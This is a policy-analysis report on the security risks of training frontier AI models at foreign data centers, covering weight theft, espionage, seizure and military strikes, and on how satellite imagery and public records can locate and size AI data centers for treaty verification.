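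Besides the weights, the most valuable secrets a spy could get from a training site are the methods that make training more efficient. RAND, an American research institute, considers these methods harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Relocation may help slightly, because the people who understand the methods best can supervise the run from home, though some of the code has to be sent abroad.

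The remaining defenses are fairly ordinary. A developer can occupy a whole building, vet the staff, inspect hardware on arrival and find out who its neighbors are. Governments could require these measures, but Shah and Feldman list several American attempts that failed. A 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies verify which customers were using their servers to train AI. A January 2025 rule would have limited where companies could store model weights. The Trump administration also shelved a draft restriction on Chinese equipment in American data centers.

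A coalition's intelligence services can detect undeclared training runs through the same weaknesses that expose those runs to other spies. Shared buildings, local contractors and landlords who talk all make a run harder to keep secret. Journalists uncovered several Chinese runs in Southeast Asia, and a professional intelligence service should be able to do at least as well.

### Weight theft

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 TB and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Training such a model might take 5×10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $430 million at the Gulf site in the cost model, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. A single rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips has about 13 TB of fast memory, more than enough to run the model.

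An owner that loses machines can claim on insurance, order more and resume from a saved checkpoint, but it can't undo the theft of model weights. The owner still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft for months, and it can't ensure that the thief deletes the stolen one. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and no monitoring agreement between the original developer and a government would affect the stolen copy.

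RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the standard work on the theft of model weights. It identifies 38 ways to attack them and defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers a developer could probably stop at each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
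| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Leading developers seem to be around the middle of the scale. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts their security at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop states. Neither estimate rests on a published audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* finds that current best practice doesn't reach the top level.

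Security standards for AI data centers are being developed. When IAPS published its analysis, nobody had written one specifically for these facilities. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a standard for the highest security level. The agenda of a July workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists talks on that standard, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centers. A customer could soon require a foreign landlord to meet a written standard, although this wouldn't make the landlord's government any less capable.

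The public record contains leaks and break-ins, but no confirmed case of a state copying a frontier model's weights from a data center. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with researchers. IAPS describes a significant breach at OpenAI the same year, which the company did not report to the authorities because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group could use the model, which is much less serious than having the weights, but the contractor's role is relevant to relocation because a foreign site depends heavily on contractors.

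This record is probably incomplete. Companies generally don't have to report such incidents, and a competent thief wouldn't announce one.

IAPS also points out an advantage for the defender, which is that weights are far too big to memorize or read out over the phone. Suppose the operator limits all outgoing traffic from a training site to 10 megabits per second. Copying 2 TB over the network would then take

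$$\frac{2\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}\times 8}{10^{7}\ \text{bits per second}} = 1.6\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 18 days. At 1 megabit per second it would take 185 days, longer than the training run. A training site can live with a tight limit most of the time, because it sends out little besides progress reports and an occasional checkpoint. A site that serves millions of users can't.

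The limit does not stop someone from physically removing the storage. Encryption can help if the developer keeps the keys in its home country and releases them only to hardware that proves it is running the approved software. If the host state seized the site, the developer could withhold the keys, leaving the host with the chips but no usable model. However, researchers showed in 2025 that physical access can defeat some widely used versions of this protection. A host state can have that access for as long as it wants, far longer than the few minutes a thief gets.

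### Attack

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire suppression caused further damage, according to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the Royal United Services Institute, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

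Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and networks, so that one accident can't stop the whole region. This worked only partly in the UAE. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that on 3 March two of the three zones there were still badly impaired, and that the third was running but had trouble with services that depended on the others.

The outages then lasted far longer than a normal technical failure:

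- In early April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies, another strike hit Amazon's Bahrain operation (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*).
- On 30 April Amazon said repairs in both countries would take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026)). Some workloads in the UAE were still running normally, Tom's Hardware reported.
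- The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, which collapsed in July (Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026)).
- Iran hit a site at Askar in Bahrain on 18 and 21 July and another at Zallaq on 24 July, according to conflict-monitoring data that ICTbusiness cites.
- On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

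By then the Bahrain region had been disrupted for 198 days, longer than the 145-day example run. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months". Amazon said the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the system could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

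Iranian state media's claim that missiles destroyed the Bahrain facility in the July strikes needs some caution. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* summarizes Bloomberg's check of independent satellite images. The images support the claim that Iran damaged two sites, but they are too coarse to show how much equipment survived.

Iran also threatened Stargate UAE. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". According to The Straits Times, two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack in the war. No strike on the campus itself is known.

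The tenants' behavior may not have mattered much. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the Amazon sites held any military work. It suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, hurt companies that matter to the American stock market, and make ordinary people feel the war by stopping their banking and payments. RUSI notes that Chinese companies also have data centers in the region, but hitting them would have put less pressure on Washington. A Chinese developer in Abu Dhabi may therefore be somewhat safer from Iran than an American one nearby.

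International law prohibits attacks on civilian data centers, but one that also does military work can be a lawful target if the military advantage outweighs the harm to civilians. RUSI points out that armed forces can't reliably tell whether a data center does military work, because cloud companies don't publish their customers' names or where each customer's work runs.

Owners can harden a site against attack. Besides moving some facilities underground, Emirati officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming and blast-resistant concrete for the rest of the AI campus. Brookings doubts that such measures are reliable against long campaigns by cheap drones, and notes that losing cooling, transformers or generators can shut down a large cluster even if every chip survives. CSIS cites the 2019 drone attack on two Saudi oil plants, which disrupted nearly half the country's production.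 Damaged undersea cables are a smaller problem for a training run, since the chips can keep running while engineers find another connection.

The cheapest protection is to keep a copy somewhere else. Most of Amazon's customers restored their operations from backups or data they could still reach. A developer can send a full checkpoint home in a few hours. With daily copies, an attack would destroy little more than a day of training, though the developer would still need another 100,000 chips to resume.

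Industry opinion has been calmer than the record might suggest. In June, before the July strikes, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026), an article in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported a view from a technology forum that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. Just Security expects large cloud companies to hesitate over new sites there, given how long Amazon's servers had been offline.

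### Which danger costs the most

A developer can compare these dangers by multiplying each event's yearly probability by the loss it would cause, then adding the results:

$$E = \sum_i p_i L_i,$$

where *p* is the probability that event *i* happens in a given year and *L* is the loss in dollars. Nobody has good data for either, so the numbers below are assumptions. They describe the 100 MW, $4 billion site from the cost model, with a frontier model's weights on it, in a host country that is friendly but near a possible conflict. The attack row assumes that a strike destroys half the site and delays the owner by about a year. None of the losses allow for insurance or compensation.

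| Event | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.5% | $4 billion | $20 million |
| Spying, without the weights | 10% | $0.5 billion | $50 million |
| Weight theft | 5% | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Attack | 2% | $2.5 billion | $50 million |
| **Total** | | | **$370 million** |

Weight theft makes up two-thirds of the total, mostly because exclusive possession of the model is assumed to be worth $5 billion. If the loss were only the $430 million it cost to train the model, the theft row would fall to about $22 million, less than spying or attack. A company whose business depends on being ahead of its rivals would probably choose the higher figure.

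But the total is a poor guide to whether a developer should move, because theft and spying happen at home too. Suppose the yearly probabilities at home are 4% for theft, 8% for spying, and close to zero for seizure and attack. The expected loss at home is then $240 million, and moving adds $130 million a year: $50 million each from theft and attack, $20 million from seizure, and $10 million from spying. That is about four times the Gulf site's extra yearly costs in the cost model, which were $33 million.

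The attack term varies most between countries. If there is a 20% chance of war near the site in a given year, and a 50% chance that such a war reaches the site, the attack probability is 10% and the expected loss is $250 million. Both probabilities are guesses, but after 2026 they are hard to dismiss for an American company's site in the Gulf. A site in Johor would have almost none of that risk.

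The same reasoning roughly answers Brookings' question about which work can go where, because the loss depends heavily on what a workload leaves at the site.

| Work | What is at the site | Condition that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Weights, checkpoints and training code | A trusted host, a separate building and keys held at home |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | A recent copy of the weights at each site | Few sites, all with the same security |
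| Serving a company's own finished model | Weights and users' data | Encryption and limits on the host's legal access |
| Serving a model that anyone can download | Users' data | Backups in another country |

During reinforcement learning, a developer that spreads the generation of answers over several countries gives thieves more places to steal the model's weights. If each of eight sites had an independent 5% chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing the weights from at least one of them that year would be 34%.

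IAPS argues that companies will probably spend too little on preventing breaches, because part of the harm falls on national security and on competitors. Governments therefore have a reason to set conditions even where a developer accepts the risk.

### A developer that is avoiding oversight

All of this assumes the developer is on good terms with its home state, which may then defend it abroad. China put pressure on the Netherlands over Nexperia, and American officials objected to Britain's demand on Apple. A developer that trains abroad to avoid its government's limit on training can't expect that kind of support, so it loses most of its outside help. Asking for support would also mean explaining what it was doing.

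A company investing abroad has a strong position before it builds, because the host country wants the project. Once the company has built something it can't move, the host can ask for better terms. Economists call this an "obsolescing bargain", a term from Raymond Vernon's work on multinational companies in the early 1970s. An AI developer that needs secrecy is in an even weaker position, because the host can threaten to tell the developer's home state about the training run. The host might ask for higher fees, a share of the computing or a copy of the model.

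In the example, if the yearly chance of seizure rose to 5% and the chance of weight theft to 10%, the expected loss would rise from $370 million to $800 million. If the host seized the building and also got readable weights, the loss would be $9 billion instead of $4 billion.

A developer that rents doesn't risk losing a building, but it has less control over staff, neighbors and equipment. Secrecy also makes an attack harder to rule out, because a large undeclared site near a war has no public record of civilian use. If governments later agreed to act against unauthorized sites, that would be a further risk.

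These costs should put off most commercial developers. Expected losses are $560 million a year higher than at a site at home, so moving abroad only makes sense for a company that sees enormous value in a forbidden run. But the estimate depends on the host behaving badly, and some hosts have good reasons not to.

### A host that wants the site to succeed

Governments in the Gulf, Kazakhstan and Malaysia have spent years attracting data centers. A government that seized one would scare off the owners of the others and make lenders wary. The UAE's plans for interceptors and hardened buildings show that it is also willing to pay for protection. RUSI asks whether governments should have to protect foreign-owned data centers, but a host with a few enormous sites may protect them even if it has no duty to.

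The argument works well for seizure and attack, where host and developer both want the machines to keep running, but less well for theft. A host that wants the model would guard the building against everyone else and might still take a copy. Copying would cost it nothing in electricity or rent. The developer might never discover the copy, and the host's reputation would suffer only if someone did.

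A host could also bargain with the developer for the model, offering land, power and protection in exchange for the weights or guaranteed use of them. A developer with nowhere else to train might accept. The host would then have strong reasons to keep both the site and the arrangement secret.

Several of the risks in the table don't apply when the host government or its state-backed company is training the model. The government can't expropriate itself, and it loses nothing when its own officials copy the weights. It still faces foreign spies and missiles, but it can use its own counterintelligence service and air defenses against them. The dangers of a foreign site are therefore a reasonable deterrent to a private company that wants to escape monitoring, but they hardly deter a holdout government with a national AI project.

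## What satellites and public records can measure without the host's help

Outside analysts can usually find an AI data center large enough for a frontier training run and estimate its computing power to within a factor of about two, as long as nobody has tried to hide it. They have no good way to measure how much of that computing power is in use from month to month, or to tell what the chips are computing. A holdout government with its own AI project is the host most likely to keep its electricity records secret, so a monitoring coalition may have only satellite images and public records to rely on.

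### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually finds candidate data centers through company announcements, news reports, other people's databases and social media, then looks for their exact locations in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby.

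Searching a whole country without a lead is much harder. Kazakhstan is about 1,400 times the size of Madison County. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At the lowest price, photographing all of Kazakhstan once would cost about $41 million, and all of the UAE about $1.3 million. A government could afford that, and could save most of the money by searching only near high-voltage power lines. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new roofs, but at ten meters per pixel they are too coarse to count equipment.

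Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units look like rectangular boxes with fans on top, and sit on the roof or around the building. The generators form neat rows along its sides. The substation is usually an open gray lot full of metal frames in the United States, but is often indoors in China and the UAE.

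Public records can add details that satellite images don't show. American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, their power, the planned buildings and the owner's name. The generators' total power used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites the generators increasingly cover only part of it. Many countries don't put permits online, so analysts studying sites there depend more on companies' own statements, which are often early and optimistic.

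### From fans to chips

To estimate a site's power, analysts count its cooling units, since the equipment has to remove about as much heat as the computers produce. If there are *n* units that can each remove *c* megawatts of heat, the power of the computing hardware is

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n\,c}{k},$$

where *k* is a small allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying the result by 1.2 for a large cloud company, or by 1.4 for most other operators, gives the peak demand of the whole site.

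Epoch AI estimates the cooling capacity *c* from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. This requires images with pixels no larger than about 30 centimeters. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that have two 5.5-meter fans each, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 MW.

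That was one of only two cases where the group could compare the model with a known cooling capacity, and both matched closely. Where the group had another reference value, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But the group had fitted the model to this reference data, so its errors at new sites may well be larger. The product specifications alone would allow an error of a factor of two in either direction.

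Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a larger error than miscounting it. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW for a single building, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard buildings can lead to underestimates because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

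The last step is to convert megawatts into chips. If each chip is rated at *p* watts, and the rest of the server and network multiplies that by *s*, the number of chips is

$$N = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{p\,s}.$$

For Nvidia's GB200 servers, *s* is about 1.74. The analysts then multiply *N* by the chip's speed relative to an H100. But satellite images can't show which chips a building contains, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened.

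Misidentifying the chips can distort an estimate of computing capacity more than misjudging the cooling. By the group's figures, 100 MW of computing hardware provides about 118,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia chips, but only about 48,000 at a Huawei site in China. In a holdout country that might buy from either supplier, an analyst who knew the power exactly could still be wrong about the computing capacity by a factor of two and a half.

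### A worked example: Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, explain how Epoch AI estimated the size of the Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The analysts excluded the North zone because its buildings have few or no cooling towers and so are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings with dense rooftop cooling.

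| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate power from cooling | Type, size and number of cooling units on four buildings | 286 MW |
| Allow for empty racks | Reported occupancy of about 76% in the Horinger area | About 217 MW |
| Leave out the idle building | No sign of operation in one of the four | 170 MW |
| Infer the chips | Huawei's estimated sales, with four months from sale to use | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips |
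| Convert to a common unit | About 0.76 of an H100 for each 910C | 81,000 H100-equivalents |

The result is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, much wider than Epoch AI's usual error range for power, partly because it also includes uncertainty about the chips. At the low end, the campus would need about 13 months for the 5×10^26 FLOP run in the worked example, which would still justify a coalition's attention. At the high end, it would need about three and a half months.

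Small details in the images showed which buildings were operating. In one image, water vapor appeared to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts" around them because the blades had moved between the moments when the satellite recorded each color. To check their chip count, Cottier and Bye compared it with the estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the largest sites in China.

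The images also gave plenty of warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later, by June 2025. But counting finished buildings would have dated the start of operations too early. Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, but the analysts saw no convincing signs of operation until May 2026.

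Horinger is an easier test than it looks, because China publishes quite a lot about its data centers. The 76% occupancy figure came from a public report. Without it, the estimate for the three working buildings would have been about 224 MW instead of 170 MW. A local government announcement showed that the idle building had passed its completion checks in September, and Huawei's documents indicated that the campus had servers designed for large AI models. If a host published none of this, analysts would have to rely on satellite images of the rooftops, and the range of their estimates would be wider.

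### How much of the world's computing the catalog covers

Epoch AI's catalog now has 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing hardware, an average of nearly 160 MW each. Estimates of its share of the world's AI computing vary with the unit and the date. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the catalog covered 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI measures coverage by computing power, and on 3 December it estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The catalog grew between the two estimates, and large new sites tend to have the fastest chips, so adding them raises its share of computing power more than its share of chips.

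These percentages are not detection rates, because the group looks mainly for sites that will reach about 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and for sites that opened in 2024 or later. Most of the missing computing is probably at sites it never looked for. The catalog also can't show how often a determined search would fail, since nobody has a complete list to compare it with.

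Two independent lists of sites would help estimate how many sites both had missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If one team found 96 sites, another found 120, and 80 were on both lists, the same method would give an estimate of 96 × 120 / 80 = 144 sites, including eight on neither list. The estimate would be too low if both teams relied on the same news stories, and both would probably miss a well-hidden site.

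Commercial analysts already have long lists of data centers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a building-by-building survey of more than 1,000 Chinese data centers, including ordinary ones as well as those for AI, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. It also reports that published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15. Analysts can therefore know individual Chinese campuses fairly well and still disagree widely about the national total, which a coalition would need to know to limit a state's total computing.

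### Tests of satellite detection

The often-repeated threshold of 10 MW comes from a small experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, on satellite images of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

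Four misses are too few to show that small sites are invisible. If the program could detect half of them, it would still miss four in a row about one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap. The number of larger sites in the sample is unclear. Clymer also needed to know which buildings were data centers to score the answers, so the sample couldn't include a successfully hidden site.

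False alarms matter at least as much in a real search. If a country had 10,000 large industrial buildings and Clymer's program wrongly flagged 2% of them, analysts would have 200 false leads to check alongside perhaps three or four real sites. It is unclear how often the program made this mistake.

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with public statements at two sites. One was a 100 MW data center that Khazna, the region's largest data center builder, planned in Ajman, UAE. In October 2024 Khazna announced that construction had started and the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. An image from the day before the announcement showed disturbed ground, as expected.

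In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images ruled out the original opening date. In the same April announcement, the company moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. A coalition that relied on the 2024 announcement would have put the opening more than a year too early.

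The other site was xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The analyst could infer that a similar substation nearby would also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's plans supported this. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole facility ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had sought permits for only 15. Public complaints followed, and by October satellite images showed 12 turbines.

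The study covered only two sites, and the analyst knew where both were before starting. The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's catalog, so the study isn't a fully independent check of the catalog's methods. It supports the view that images are good for catching false claims about construction at a declared site, but provides no evidence that they would uncover an undeclared one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably identify even very large data centers without already knowing their location, because the buildings may look too generic.

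This doubt seems too pessimistic for an open site with rows of cooling towers, given what Epoch AI found in Mississippi. But Epoch AI knew which county to search, and the doubt is reasonable when the search covers a whole country.

### Small sites and hidden ones

Size matters so much because of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly findable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need at least 10 MW. The computers would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, but they need large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

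A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Sites this small matter less for a frontier run, because 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years to finish the worked example. They would matter much more if developers combined many of them or learned to train dangerous models with far less computing.

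All of this assumes that nobody is hiding anything. If a state tries to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider a site at the top of that range, which is the size of the one in the worked example, difficult to conceal, but they stress that the evidence on concealment is thin. Concealment makes every step of an estimate less certain, from the location to the amount of cooling, and public research gives no reliable way to tell by how much. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better than the published work suggests.

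Counting the world's chips gives another upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, the most that a hidden cluster could contain.

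A million chips is a very loose limit. It is ten times the number in the worked example, and a million of Nvidia's newer chips would equal about 2.5 million H100s. The figure is also partly a judgment about how many more owners researchers could identify.

Ownership records also don't show where a chip is. A company whose purchases are well documented could put some of its chips in an undeclared building, especially if its own government asked it to. Those chips would count as traced, so they would not be included in the million. The bound is therefore more useful against a private group that has to collect chips from obscure sellers than against a state that controls a large legitimate buyer.

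The chip count is much more useful when a coalition can compare it with satellite images of each country. If export records show that 45,000 of Nvidia's newest chips went to Kazakhstan, analysts should be able to find cooling equipment there for about 115 MW. If they find enough for only 40 MW, the coalition can ask the seller to explain the gap. A supplier state could do this without the host's help, but only for chips that it had licensed or otherwise tracked.

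### Underwater sites

A few companies have put data centers on the seabed, where ordinary land surveillance would miss them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could use them for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, which undersea cables can easily carry, and the sea would cool it.

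Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour. A technician on land can often fix the problem by cleaning a connector or plugging it back in, but with current underwater designs, operators have to raise the whole capsule to the surface.

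In Microsoft's underwater trial off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, about one-eighth as many servers failed as at a comparable site on land. But the trial's single capsule drew only 240 kW and contained none of the AI chips used in large training runs. Teague and colleagues assume 2 MW capsules, which are larger than any independently verified underwater capsule, and a state would still need 75 to 100 of them. A well-funded government could install many spare parts and accept long delays, but this makes sense only if it values secrecy more than speed or money.

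Such a cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. In a calm lake, 150 MW of heat would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or as much as 2.4°C in summer, which a thermal satellite might detect. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat until it could not be distinguished from natural variation. Transformers also give off a steady hum, but a microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick it up, usually inside the host's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumps make similar sounds, so the hum alone would be weak evidence of a cluster.

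Monitors would have a much better chance during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot those that stop broadcasting. Building the capsules takes skills like those of submarine makers, whose shipyards are few and visible from above. Frequent repairs would bring ships back to the same place throughout the run.

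Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a site on land than at sea. That is probably even more true of some likely host states, since Uzbekistan has no coast and the Persian Gulf is shallow and very warm in summer. A coalition should monitor cable ships, which costs little, but give most of its attention to undeclared sites on land.

### Thermal images and access in wartime

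Thermal images could reduce one of the biggest uncertainties, whether a finished site is running. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released one of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations at a resolution of 3.5 meters (SatVu, 2025). According to DataCentreNews UK, the company can take such images by day or night, and a future group of satellites could return to the same place up to 20 times a day.

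Twenty thermal images a day would be outsiders' closest substitute for an electricity meter. Analysts could see a site start up, sit idle for a week, or run much harder than its owner admitted. For now, this is only a plan described by the seller. Estimating power use from heat would require tests at sites with known power use, in different weather, because sunlight, wind and nearby industry all affect the images. The Rockdale site belongs to a Bitcoin mining company, but its heat would look much the same if the machines were training an AI model.

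Clouds block ordinary satellite photographs and most thermal images, which is a particular problem in tropical places such as Johor. Satellite radar works through cloud and is useful for tracking construction, but its images are harder to interpret.

Governments can cut off access to commercial satellite images during wars. In 2001 the American government bought exclusive rights to a commercial satellite's images of Afghanistan. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing. A coalition that buys its images from companies in one country therefore depends on that country's government, and could lose access when a host state is most secretive.

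Governments have a reason for such restrictions, because an image that helps an inspector can also help aim a missile. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reports that Iran bought a satellite from a Chinese company and used it to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. After Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf, the owners of AI sites there may also want fewer detailed pictures of their cooling plants published. But if Chinese companies kept selling the images, a ban by American suppliers wouldn't remove them from the market, and it could leave a coalition's independent researchers with less information than the governments that threaten the sites.

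The Chinese company reportedly needed only 16 Nvidia chips to train its recognition software, so a coalition is unlikely to lack the computing power to build a program that searches for data centers. The Federation of American Scientists says the harder parts are collecting enough labeled images and distinguishing data centers from other industrial buildings.

### What outsiders lose without utility records

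Satellite estimates give a site's capacity, but Epoch AI finds that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of that because of idle time and maintenance. Horinger, for example, has an estimated 170 MW of computing hardware. With Epoch AI's usual error factor of 1.4, its true capacity is probably between 121 and 238 MW. Its average use could therefore be anywhere from about 73 to 190 MW, whereas an electricity bill would show the actual figure.

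Utility records would also show how the load changed over time. By late August 2026, after nearly three years of construction and use, analysts had seven high-resolution images of Horinger. Epoch AI's timeline has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, a gap of almost nine months and long enough for a complete 145-day run. Vapor above a tower on one day is good evidence that the building works, but it can't show what happened the rest of the year. Monthly records could show that a site had run at full power all winter, which would help a coalition judge how much training was possible.

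Training and inference look alike in satellite images, and Epoch AI finds that cloud companies often keep their contracts with AI developers secret. Analysts can look for signs of a training run in job advertisements, company statements or the release of a new model months later, but a state-backed project may produce none of these.

Hourly electricity records might also help show whether a site is training models. If a site mainly answers questions from people in nearby time zones, its load may fall at night, whereas a training run keeps chips busy around the clock. But operators often fill quiet hours with other work, and users may live all over the world, so a steady load wouldn't prove that the site was training a model. Better evidence would require an on-site meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated, and therefore the host's consent.

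## Treaty drafts and the theory of holdouts

A coalition has a good chance of keeping a frontier training run out of a small holdout country by withholding chips, but it is much less likely to stop the run once the chips are working there. Neither approach is likely to stop a major power that makes its own chips, so the most detailed AI treaty draft assumes that the United States and China both join.

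### When a developer and a host would agree

A developer gains from moving a run to a holdout if

$$V - K - qS > 0,$$

where *V* is the value of the run to the developer, *K* is the extra cost of moving, *q* is the chance that someone detects the run and stops it before it finishes, and *S* is the loss if that happens. *S* includes *V*, because a developer that loses its run doesn't get the model.

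Suppose a home state forbids a run worth $5 billion (*V*), and the developer owns a $4 billion site abroad that it would lose if caught. *S* is then $9 billion. The extra yearly costs and risks estimated in earlier sections total about $600 million for a developer avoiding oversight, and that figure serves as *K*. The move stops being profitable when *q* reaches (*V* − *K*)/*S*, or 49%.

| Case | V, $ billion | K, $ billion | S, $ billion | Chance of being stopped that deters the move |
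|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 5 | 0.6 | 9 | 49% |
| Moving costs twice as much | 5 | 1.2 | 9 | 42% |
| Home state adds a $5 billion penalty | 5 | 0.6 | 14 | 31% |
| Developer rents and has no site to lose | 5 | 0.6 | 5 | 88% |
| Run is worth $20 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 24 | 81% |

Making the move more expensive does little to deter developers. Penalties at home deter them more, but only if they still have staff, assets or customers there. A developer that rents computing capacity is hard to deter because it can lose only the run. As *V* grows, the threshold approaches 100% whatever the penalties, so a government that thinks a model will decide its security may accept almost any risk of losing the run.

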